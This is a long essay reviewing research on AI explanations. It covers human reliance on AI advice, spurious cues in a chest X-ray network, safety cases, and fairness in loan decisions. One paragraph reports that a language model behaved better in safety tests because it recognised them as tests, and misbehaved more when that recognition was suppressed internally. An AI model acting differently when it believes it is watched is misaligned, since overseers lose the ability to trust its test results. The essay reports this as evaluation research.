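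Bansal and colleagues' comparison is also strict, because all the assisted groups saw confidence scores. Explanations did not improve on those scores, but they might still be better than advice alone. Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 199 participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. About half saw LIME highlights with the AI's advice. Without highlights, participants corrected 29.6% of their errors after right advice and kept 71.9% of their right answers after wrong advice. With highlights, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. Only the increase in corrected errors was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.05).

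The 71.9% is more likely a sign that people rarely changed their minds than, as Schemmer and colleagues read it, a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Without highlights, people gave up 28.1% of their right answers after wrong advice, almost the same as the 29.6% of errors they corrected after right advice. With highlights, the figures were 30.6% and 38.9%, and this wider gap does suggest some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

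Participants' accuracy supports this. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time, so following it indiscriminately could not have helped. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points between participants' first and final answers with highlights and fell by 1.6 points without them (p = 0.02). This is one of the better results for explanations, but it is small, and participants with highlights still ended up only 56% accurate on a task where guessing gives 50%. The drop in resistance to wrong advice is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5.

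A later experiment that measured the same two ratios had results closer to the worked example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included similar examples corrected more of their own errors than people who saw only the important features, but they kept fewer of their right answers after wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are very imprecise, with the gain between 0.3% and 32.9% and the loss between 1.0% and 24.6%.

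Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to change how people use advice through "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them decide for themselves first. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), such techniques reduce overreliance but increase under-reliance. If forcing made the radiologist keep her right answer in 6 of the 10 cases instead of 4, but correct only 15 of her 30 errors instead of 18, she would end with 71 correct answers, one fewer than before. Forcing also takes time and effort, which matters to someone with 80 X-rays to read in a night.

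*Does More Advice Help?* also cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between decisions made with AI advice alone and decisions made with AI advice plus explanations. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that gains when the advice is right cancel out losses when it is wrong, as in most of Bansal and colleagues' results. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

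### Results since 2025

Newer studies mostly use explanations written in ordinary language. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that such explanations cause overreliance, which fits Steyvers and colleagues' results on long explanations. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that the user would then reject less good advice without accepting much more bad advice, and would read the explanation more critically.

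*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without written explanations under two ways of presenting the advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one and 3.8 in the other. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the overall gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

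The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which reports two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions relevant here, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

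The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. Always choosing the better of the two agents' answers would have given 77.6%, so the players contributed more than a choice between the agents. In 5.5% of cases, they reached the right answer when neither they nor the agents had it at first. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios would not count these cases.

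Teams gave up only 1.7% of their right answers for wrong ones, a far lower rate than in the earlier experiments. However, this figure includes questions on which an agent agreed with the team, so the team had little reason to switch. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time. Teams did even worse when an agent agreed with their mistake, failing to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time.

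Players switched from wrong answers to right ones 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. In one game, one agent agreed with the players' answer, while a less confident agent gave a different one. A player preferred the second agent's answer because its explanation cited the question's text, and the team correctly switched to it.

Gor and colleagues also compared the features of explanations associated with right answers with those associated with players' choices. Explanations for right answers tended to show an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, as rated by a language model. Players tended to choose explanations with quotations and with wording close to the question. Use of evidence was the only feature that ranked near the top for both right answers and players' choices.

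These are correlations, as Gor and colleagues point out. An agent may cite clues more easily when the question is easy or when it has the right answer. Every team saw explanations, so there is no comparison with advice alone. In recordings of the games, players gave the agents' agreement as their reason for 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge for 35.0% and an explanation for only 4.4%. Practice may have mattered more than the explanations. When the agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% of the time by the end.

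### Why the results are mixed

One account is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence, so they follow the system more often without examining its reasons. If this is right, explanations should increase acceptance of right and wrong advice alike. This happened with Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews and logic questions, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also found no sign of a difference between right and wrong advice. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in Lai and Tan's earlier study of fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than people that accepting more of its advice still raised their accuracy.

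The account fits some results less well. In Zhang and colleagues' small experiment, explanations didn't change how often people accepted advice, and on the book reviews they helped people handle wrong advice better. Schemmer and colleagues' highlights also didn't raise reported trust in the AI, although one would expect a sign of competence to raise it.

Another account is that checking an explanation takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it, especially when mistakes have minor consequences. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) studied this with mazes. As Fok and Weld describe the idea, an AI indicates whether a maze has a way through and highlights the path. Following a highlighted path is far quicker than searching for one, so people can catch the AI's mistakes with little effort. Fok and Weld argue that even a path covering 90% of the route might save enough effort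 to be useful.

The effort account also explains why cognitive forcing reduces overreliance, since forcing makes people do some of the work. It explains the beer review results less well. Participants who saw explanations could glance at a few highlighted words in a second or two and earned money for catching the AI's mistakes, yet they did no better than participants who saw only the AI's confidence.

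Fok and Weld argue that most explanations do not let users verify the answer, however hard they try. An AI might classify a film review as positive and highlight its praise for the special effects. The highlights are accurate, but the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible, so the user still has to read the whole review. But if a user asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a reliable encyclopedia, the user can check the answer at once.

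Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks by whether the explanations let users verify the AI's answer. All five tasks with such explanations, including mazes and several question-answering tasks, reached complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did better than either could alone. Fok and Weld could not credit explanations with this result in any of the other 24 tasks.

The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results had been published. One of the five, a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, whose team included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same study among those where the AI was better on its own.

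The verification account also concerns a high standard, complementary performance. An explanation could fall short of that standard and still help people somewhat. Schemmer and colleagues' highlights seem to have done so, even though highlighted words cannot prove that a review is fake. Gor and colleagues' results fit the account better, because a player can compare a cited clue with the question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a related difference: people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. This does not show that evidence made them cautious, because sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence.

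The effort and verification accounts overlap, since an explanation that takes an hour to check is not much better than one that nobody can check. Researchers could separate them by keeping the explanation the same and paying people much more for right answers. Higher pay should help people catch more mistakes if effort is the obstacle, but not if the explanation lacks the information they need.

For the pneumonia network, verification looks like the harder problem. If the heatmap highlights the ward's marker in the corner of the image, the radiologist can see that the reason is bad, but the patient may still have pneumonia. She therefore has to read the X-ray from scratch, and if she rejects the answer because the reason is bad, she may reject a correct diagnosis. If the heatmap highlights a cloudy patch instead, as in the tumour case, she may need another test to settle the diagnosis, and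 a better heatmap would not replace that test.

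## Safety: what a user can learn about harmful failures

A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis protects one patient, but the safety of the pneumonia network depends on every patient it will assess, including patients unlike any its developers tested. Ras and colleagues want safety in any network whose decisions can affect human life, wealth or public policy, even indirectly. They require such a network to operate consistently, guard against harmful choices, be reliable in both standard and exceptional conditions, and give feedback on how conditions influence its decisions. These requirements don't set a limit on acceptable harm or provide a way to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one.

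### Risk and uncertainty

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, use a definition from engineering in which safety is the reduction of both risk and uncertainty about harm. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold, so a bad film recommendation doesn't count. Risk is the expected severity of harm, which developers can calculate if they know the probabilities. Uncertainty exists when nobody knows the probabilities, although someone could in principle find them out.

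Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, by causing an unnecessary follow-up, and a missed case of pneumonia does 50. Among 1,000 patients, network A raises 45 false alarms and misses 5 cases, which adds up to 45 + 5 × 50 = 295 units of harm. Network B raises 5 false alarms and misses 25 cases, which adds up to 5 + 25 × 50 = 1,255. Network B is more accurate (97% against 95%), but it carries more than four times the risk.

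These figures only hold for patients like those in the test. Training lowers the average error on past examples, which helps with risk but does nothing about uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe several ways this can go wrong. The training data may come from a different population. Some kinds of patient may hardly appear in it, in which case the network's answers for them depend on assumptions built into its design. And a small clinic sees too few patients for averages to protect it, so a network with a low expected cost could still do a lot of harm there. (Some decision theorists think probabilities can express all uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh keep the two apart, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim did with incompleteness.)

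Under this definition, society decides how much harm is acceptable. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that people tolerate hundreds of thousands of deaths a year from motor vehicles but only tens from commercial aircraft.

### Robustness and trust

Robustness contributes to safety only when a network's answers are good to begin with. A network that answers "no pneumonia" to every X-ray is perfectly robust, since blurring the image never changes its answer, but it would be dangerous to use.

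Ras and colleagues connect consistent operation to trust, and they call trust a prerequisite for considering a system safe to use. If trust is an attitude, the second claim is wrong, because a radiologist's dislike of a good network doesn't make it more dangerous.

Ras and colleagues may instead be using their own definition of trust, where a user no longer needs to check the network's decisions. But a hospital could safely use a network that does need checking if a doctor reads every X-ray anyway and the network only decides which ones she reads first. It does seem wrong to call a network safe to use unsupervised while its decisions still need checking. Trust can also make a system less safe, because a doctor who stops checking removes a safeguard.

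### What developers can measure and users can see

Each of the four requirements allows some kind of test, but the radiologist sees little of it:

| Requirement | What developers can measure | What the radiologist can see |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent operation | How often the answer changes when they slightly blur, rotate or brighten an X-ray | One answer per patient, which tells her nothing about consistency |
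| Guarding against harmful choices | How many errors remain after the network refers doubtful cases to a doctor | Which patients the network referred |
| Reliability in exceptional conditions | Error rates for other hospitals, machines and kinds of patient, and the share of unfamiliar scans that a detector catches | A warning that this scan is unfamiliar |
| Feedback on conditions | Whether users reject more wrong answers after a warning | The warning itself, such as "less accurate for patients lying down" |

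Making small changes to the X-ray tests the pneumonia network better than repeating the same image, because an ordinary network computes the same output every time. Repeating an input is more useful for testing a language model that picks its words partly at random. A pneumonia network that relies on the ward's marker could still easily pass the test of small changes, since the marker is still there after a slight blur.

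Developers can guard against harmful choices by weighting each mistake by the harm it does. Suppose a missed case of pneumonia is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. If p is the probability of pneumonia, the expected harm is 50p for answering "no pneumonia" and 1 − p for answering "pneumonia". The network should therefore answer "pneumonia" whenever 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/51 (about 2%). This only works if the network's probabilities are well calibrated.

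### Referring doubtful cases

A network can also report that it cannot give a reliable answer, and a person then examines the case instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh call this the reject option and class it as a form of safe failure, like an electrical fuse.

Suppose the network makes 100 errors on 1,000 X-rays. If the radiologist takes over the 200 X-rays on which the network's confidence is lowest, and these include 70 of the errors, the network is left with 30 errors in 800 X-rays. Its error rate falls from 10% to 3.75%. Referring 200 X-rays at random would remove only about 20 errors, leaving 80 in 800, which is still 10%. Referring the low-confidence X-rays lowers the error rate because the network's confidence tends to be lower on its wrong answers than on its right ones.

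The total number of errors also depends on the radiologist. If she misreads 20 of the 200 referred X-rays, the hospital makes 50 errors instead of 100. But cases that are hard for a network are often hard for people too, as Zhang and colleagues found with income predictions. If she misreads 70, the hospital still makes 100 errors, and she has 200 more X-rays to read.

Referral also takes time, which a hospital usually has but a self-driving car may not. For decisions made in milliseconds, Varshney and Alemzadeh think the only suitable safeguard is one that stops the system in a reasonable way, like a train's dead man's switch.

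### Scans from another hospital

Suppose a second hospital with a different X-ray machine starts using the network. It makes 250 errors on the first 1,000 scans, but it is confident about most of them. At the same cut-off as before, it refers only 100 scans, including 40 of the errors. The other 900 contain 210 errors, so 23% of the answers it gives are wrong, even though the referral rule still appears to be working.

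This can happen because a network's confidence usually depends on how far a case lies from its decision boundary, the line between its two answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that this distance is informative where there are many training examples, since the boundary runs through the region where the two classes overlap. Where there are few or no examples, the network's design mostly determines where the boundary lies, so the distance means little.

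A simplified calculation shows how confidence can rise without good reason. Suppose a network's units have no constants (b = 0) and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts its final score s into a probability. If a new machine doubles every brightness value in an image of the same lungs, every unit's output doubles, and so does the final score. A score of 2, or 88% confidence, becomes a score of 4, or 98%.

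Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person, however confident the network is. One way to find such cases is to compare a scan's inner-layer values with those of the training images. If even the nearest match is far away, the scan is referred to a person. Developers have to choose the cutoff distance, and a strict cutoff might refer every scan from the second hospital, which would be safe but would make the network useless there.

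Users cannot reliably tell from a heatmap whether an image is unlike those the network was trained on. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) compared the heatmaps a network produced for unfamiliar images with those from a network trained on that kind of image. In some settings the two sets of heatmaps looked similar, so inspecting them would not have warned a user that the images were unfamiliar to the network.

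### Huskies and wolves

A detector of unfamiliar scans will not find the ward's marker either, because X-rays with the marker are familiar to the network and it is confident about them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test accuracy often misses such cues too. Explanations are therefore an obvious place to look for them.

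*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, contains the best-known evidence that explanations can help. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

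Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct, but the classifier mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME explanations, which marked the parts of each photograph the classifier had used.

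| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but it happened in favourable conditions. Snow is easy to recognise and clearly irrelevant to what a wolf is. The students knew about spurious correlations, and nearly half had thought of the background before they saw any explanation. The study also had no control group that answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from looking a second time.

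In another experiment in the same paper, closer to a practical safety decision, Ribeiro and colleagues had two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. The first used names and header text that had nothing to do with religion. It scored 94.0% on the original test data but only 57.3% on a new collection of websites. They had removed many of these features from the second by hand, and it scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the websites. Someone choosing by accuracy on the original test data would have picked the worse classifier. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, could mostly pick the better one from explanations of a few posts, and here too a layperson could easily see that a header was a bad reason for a classification.

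### Cues the user does not suspect

Later experiments were less encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network chose the matching animal 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned to use the background. Heatmaps from the methods they tested did give weight to the background.

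They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognised dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the software for sale. With a normal network, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 across three heatmap methods. With a network that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps did not mark what they expected, but some recommended the software anyway. Participants rejected networks with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predictions were wrong.

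*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) then tested what happens when the user doesn't know which cue to look for. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead.

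To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images the network had assigned to another class and counted how often it switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a network spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. With this test, they knew what a good explanation should show.

When the tag was in the image, heatmaps of the spurious network marked it fairly well. They scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated images score near 0. But heatmaps of the normal network, which did not use the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same map, so a radiologist could easily conclude from one that a sound network was defective. All the heatmap methods had trouble with the blurred background, which has no outline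 to mark. If none of the images a tester looks at contains the tag, no heatmap can point to it.

In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants learned in advance that there might be spurious cues, and others did not. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
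|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Concept scores measure how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "stripes", influences the network's output. They were the only explanations that led people to reject the spurious network, and only when people knew about possible cues. This makes sense because a user has to think of a concept before the method can test it.

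Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who had not been warned. This seems slightly harsh, because heatmaps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3 while leaving the normal network at 4. The explanations therefore raised some doubt, but a tester who is only unsure may still approve a dangerous network for hospital use.

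*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different methods do so. A high score would mean that a method's explanations contain the information, but not that a busy radiologist would notice it.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased networks

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. In 2022 and early 2023, these clinicians reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Of the clinicians, 226 saw the AI's predictions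 with heatmaps and 231 saw the predictions alone.

Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI, then six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

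Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The AI changed it as follows:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Heatmaps might have prevented more than half of the loss of accuracy, or none of it. According to a report in The Hospitalist, the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed more diseases that patients did not have.

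Jabbour says in the same report that the heatmaps were meant to be obvious, since the model was focusing entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. The team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model. Perhaps they didn't because a heatmap shows where a model finds its evidence but not what the evidence means. To a clinician, a bright patch over the ribs could be a sign of age, a fault in the heatmap or an unfamiliar sign of disease. Radiologists might have done better than general hospital staff, and clinicians might act differently on a ward than in a web survey. Still, these participants were much closer to real users than the testers of dog-breed software.

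The experiment is several years old, but newer evidence is consistent with it. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians about visual, textual and combined explanations. Of these, 88% thought it important that an AI explain its diagnosis, and half trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation types tested. The sample is small, but the result doesn't suggest that better presentation has solved the problem.

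*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that explanations can be useful even though they may fail to expose spurious cues. It cites a 2024 experiment in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps. Jabbour and colleagues' results with the standard model are compatible with this. But higher average accuracy does not offset every danger. If heatmaps help with most patients but do little when a network fails systematically for everyone over 80, the hospital still needs another way to discover that failure.

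### Newer ways of finding cues

Much of the recent work tries to find spurious cues before a network enters clinical use, and relies less on a person noticing something odd in a single heatmap. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) tests for such cues in chest X-rays. The test requires knowing which part of the image should matter, but not guessing what the cue might be. Using 93,203 X-rays, the researchers trained some networks on full images and others on images with a box covering the lungs.

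Networks trained and tested only on chest X-rays with the lungs removed still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60. So the area around the lungs contains a lot of information about the diagnosis. Networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, which suggests that ordinary networks use this information, something the first result alone doesn't show. Some of the information may be legitimate, since signs of certain diseases lie just outside the lungs. Cutting out part of an image may itself cause errors.

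A more direct test changes one feature and keeps the rest of the image the same. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses a generative model to show how the same patient's X-ray would look from another direction. The researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, and used ten levels of correlation between the X-ray's direction and the disease in the training data. As the correlation grew stronger, the AUC declined gradually on the original images but fell towards chance on the altered ones, so testing on the original images alone would have missed most of the problem.

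Generating such images takes effort, so *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first screens possible cues with existing data. It looks at examples where the cue is present but the answer associated with it is wrong. For the pneumonia network, these would be healthy patients whose X-rays have the marker. Suppose the network diagnoses pneumonia in 40 of 100 such patients (40%), but in only 45 of 900 healthy patients without the marker (5%). That difference is too large to be chance. But the marked patients might also differ in other ways, because they come from a ward full of sick people, so the next step is to erase the marker from their X-rays and see whether the diagnoses change.

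Other methods try to suggest cues that nobody has thought of. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) collects the sound segments that explain a classifier's decisions, has audio-language models describe them, and uses another language model to extract a list of recurring concepts, which a person then reviews. This seems easier than spotting a pattern across hundreds of separate explanations, but it depends on the descriptions being right.

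*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method for finding spurious cues in image classifiers. The method splits the values in a network's inner layers into separate concepts, then calculates how a small training step to correct the network's errors would change each one. Concepts that reflect a spurious cue tend to become more active when the step corrects missed cases and less active when it corrects false alarms, while concepts that reflect genuine evidence change more evenly. Suppressing the concepts suspected of being spurious substantially improved accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy on two standard datasets. The biases in these datasets were already known, so it is less clear how well the method would work on an unknown bias in a hospital.

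### Safety cases and evidence from inside the model

Developers and regulators in fields such as aviation have long had to combine different kinds of evidence. They often do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the pneumonia network, the stated use might be to decide which adult X-rays a radiologist at one hospital reads first, on condition that she reads all of them within a day. If the hospital then used the network for children, or let it send patients home, the argument would no longer apply.

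The main claim rests on smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Error rates for different groups of patients support the claim that the network rarely delays urgent cases, and tests with scans from other machines support the claim that it recognises unfamiliar images. Explanations could support the claim that it does not rely on the ward's marker. Heatmaps that never highlight the marker would be weak evidence for this, because heatmaps often mislead. Developers would have stronger evidence if they erased the marker from 500 X-rays and only two of the network's answers changed.

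In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Jia, McDermid and colleagues worked through a real example, a system that advised doctors when to take patients off a ventilator, and showed where explanations could enter the safety argument. They concluded that explanation methods can contribute valuable evidence but cannot assure safety by themselves. Varshney and Alemzadeh give one reason for this limit. If people can read the model itself, they can find a harmful rule and remove it. But an explanation added afterwards is not the rule the network uses, so correcting what the explanation shows does not guarantee that the hazard has gone.

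Developers of language models have begun to publish evidence from model internals in system cards, the documents that describe a model and its tests at release. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 addresses the problem that a model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which a record of its good behaviour in tests would not have revealed.

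The specialist who judges such evidence has access to the model's weights, the training data and enough computing power to repeat the tests. The radiologist has none of these, so she has to rely on the specialist's conclusions, ideally with a clear statement of which patients and machines they cover. But she finds out what happened to her patients, which is evidence the specialist lacks. If the network starts missing pneumonia after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, she may be the first to notice, so the safety case must include a way for her to report this to the people who maintain it.

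## Ethics: whether a user can judge a decision against moral principles

According to Ras and colleagues, a network behaves ethically if neither its decisions nor its decision-making process violates a code of moral principles defined by the user. Ethical behavior is harder to measure than missed cases of pneumonia, which a hospital can count without first settling a moral question because nearly everyone agrees that they are a harm.

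A user may reach different moral judgements about a decision and the process behind it. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan to a man who could not have repaid it, but does so because of the neighbourhood he lives in. The loan officer may find the refusal acceptable but the reason unethical. She can judge the refusal from the man's finances, but to judge the reason she has to know what information the network used. Judging ethics therefore depends on explanations more directly than judging safety does, since developers can measure many harmful errors without knowing their cause.

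Ras and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about how to evaluate this trait. Users have different moral codes, cultures may differ on what is acceptable, and sometimes no available decision satisfies a given code. They therefore propose that a network's decisions be formed under some kind of "ethics code", rather than asking developers to make the network inherently ethical. This would let each user assess whether the network's reasoning is compatible with the principles it should follow.

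A bank's ethical code might require that its network never use an applicant's religion and that a person review every refusal close to the cut-off. Ordinary training would not produce these rules. Someone has to write them, build them into the system and test whether the system follows them. The bank's records can show whether a person reviewed the close refusals, but no record could settle whether the network followed a rule like "treat every applicant with respect".

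### Whose principles count

One objection to this criterion is that users disagree about what is moral. For example, one loan officer may regard a postcode as legitimate evidence of risk, while her colleague thinks using it punishes people for living where they can afford to. The best reply is that a published code of ethics at least helps them identify what they disagree about, though the bank must still decide whose view to follow.

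A user's moral code may also be wrong. A loan officer who thinks women should not borrow money would see nothing unethical in a network that refused every woman a loan. A defender of the definition can answer that the trait only measures fit with a code, and that colleagues, applicants and courts can criticise a code once it is written down. People also revise their principles when they learn more. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) cites research in which people changed their views on using features like race after learning that leaving such features out can make things worse for marginalised groups. This reply is reasonable, but it means accepting that a network can have the trait and still make morally wrong decisions.

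The objection I find hardest to answer on the survey's own terms would be the applicant's.

The officer uses the network, but its decision affects the applicant, and the definition leaves out the applicant's principles. The best reply to this objection is to count applicants and regulators as users too, and to show them the same code and explanations. Applicants could then use this material to argue against a decision, but they would not have the means to check it. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) points out that people without access to a system must rely on information selected by those who built it.

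### Ethics, fairness, law and accountability

A loan decision can satisfy the officer's code and still fail other standards that people often group under ethics.

Fairness between groups concerns results, such as whether similar shares of men and women get loans or whether the network makes mistakes about them equally often. Ras and colleagues describe research on fairness as narrower than their ethics trait, because it concentrates on keeping networks from relying too heavily on undesirable features. A loan officer's moral code may also cover matters unrelated to groups, such as lending to people who are likely to end up deep in debt.

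Fairness of procedure concerns how the bank reaches a decision. Deck and colleagues cite six components identified by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and correctability. An explanation may help someone detect bias, but a decision is correctable only if the bank has an appeal process.

Legality depends on jurisdiction. US law forbids lenders to consider gender, for example, but a loan officer might believe that considering it is right if it offsets past discrimination. No single network could then satisfy both her moral code and the law.

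Accountability means that someone has to justify a decision and correct it if it was wrong. Even a perfectly clear explanation of a bank's decision doesn't provide accountability if nobody at the bank has the authority to change it.

### A loan example

Suppose 500 people from Group A and 500 from Group B apply for loans. The network approves 300 from Group A (60%) and 210 from Group B (42%), so the ratio of the approval rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under a common rule in US anti-discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact. The bank would have to approve 240 people from Group B to reach 0.80.

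Group membership is not an input to the network, but postcode is, and the two groups mostly live in different parts of town:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North | 264 of 400 approved (66%) | 66 of 100 approved (66%) |
| South | 36 of 100 approved (36%) | 144 of 400 approved (36%) |
| Total | 300 of 500 approved (60%) | 210 of 500 approved (42%) |

Within each area, the network approves both groups at the same rate. The whole difference comes from where they live.

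One refused applicant from Group B lives in the South. The bank approves scores above zero, and her explanation lists income +0.9, existing debts −0.5 and postcode −0.7, for a total of −0.3. Group membership has no score because the network never received it. The explanation is completely faithful, and a Group A applicant with the same finances and postcode would get an identical one. Her explanation shows that her postcode led to the refusal, but not that 80% of Group B applicants live in the South, compared with 20% of Group A, or that the approval ratio is 0.70.

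The ratio shows the pattern, but not whether she would have repaid the loan or which of the 290 refused applicants from Group B the bank should have approved. It also doesn't show that the network made mistakes. If the 300 and 210 people it approved in the two groups were exactly those who would have repaid, it made none, and the ratio would still be 0.70. But if 300 people in Group B would have repaid, it wrongly refused at least 90. The bank cannot easily find out which is true, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

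An equal ratio can be misleading too. The bank could raise Group B's approvals to 300 by approving 90 refused applicants chosen by lottery. The groups would then have equal approval rates, but those 90 people would have received their loans by chance. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, write that a model can satisfy every standard fairness criterion in its outputs and still be deeply unfair in its reasoning.

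Removing the postcode might not close the gap, because other inputs, such as the applicant's school, could carry the same information. Deck and colleagues explain that giving little weight to a sensitive feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness between groups. Other inputs can act as proxies for the feature, which popular methods like LIME don't account for. A model may also need the sensitive feature to treat groups fairly. If richer students can pay to retake an admissions test, for instance, the same score may mean different things for different groups, and a model that ignores group membership will misjudge some of them.

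### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Despite these difficulties, many researchers expect explanations to make AI fairer. Deck and colleagues collected 175 articles on the subject, in a search that ran to September 2022, and sorted what they said into seven claims. Each has met objections:

| Claim about explanations | An objection |
|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness in general | People can understand a model perfectly and still find it unfair |
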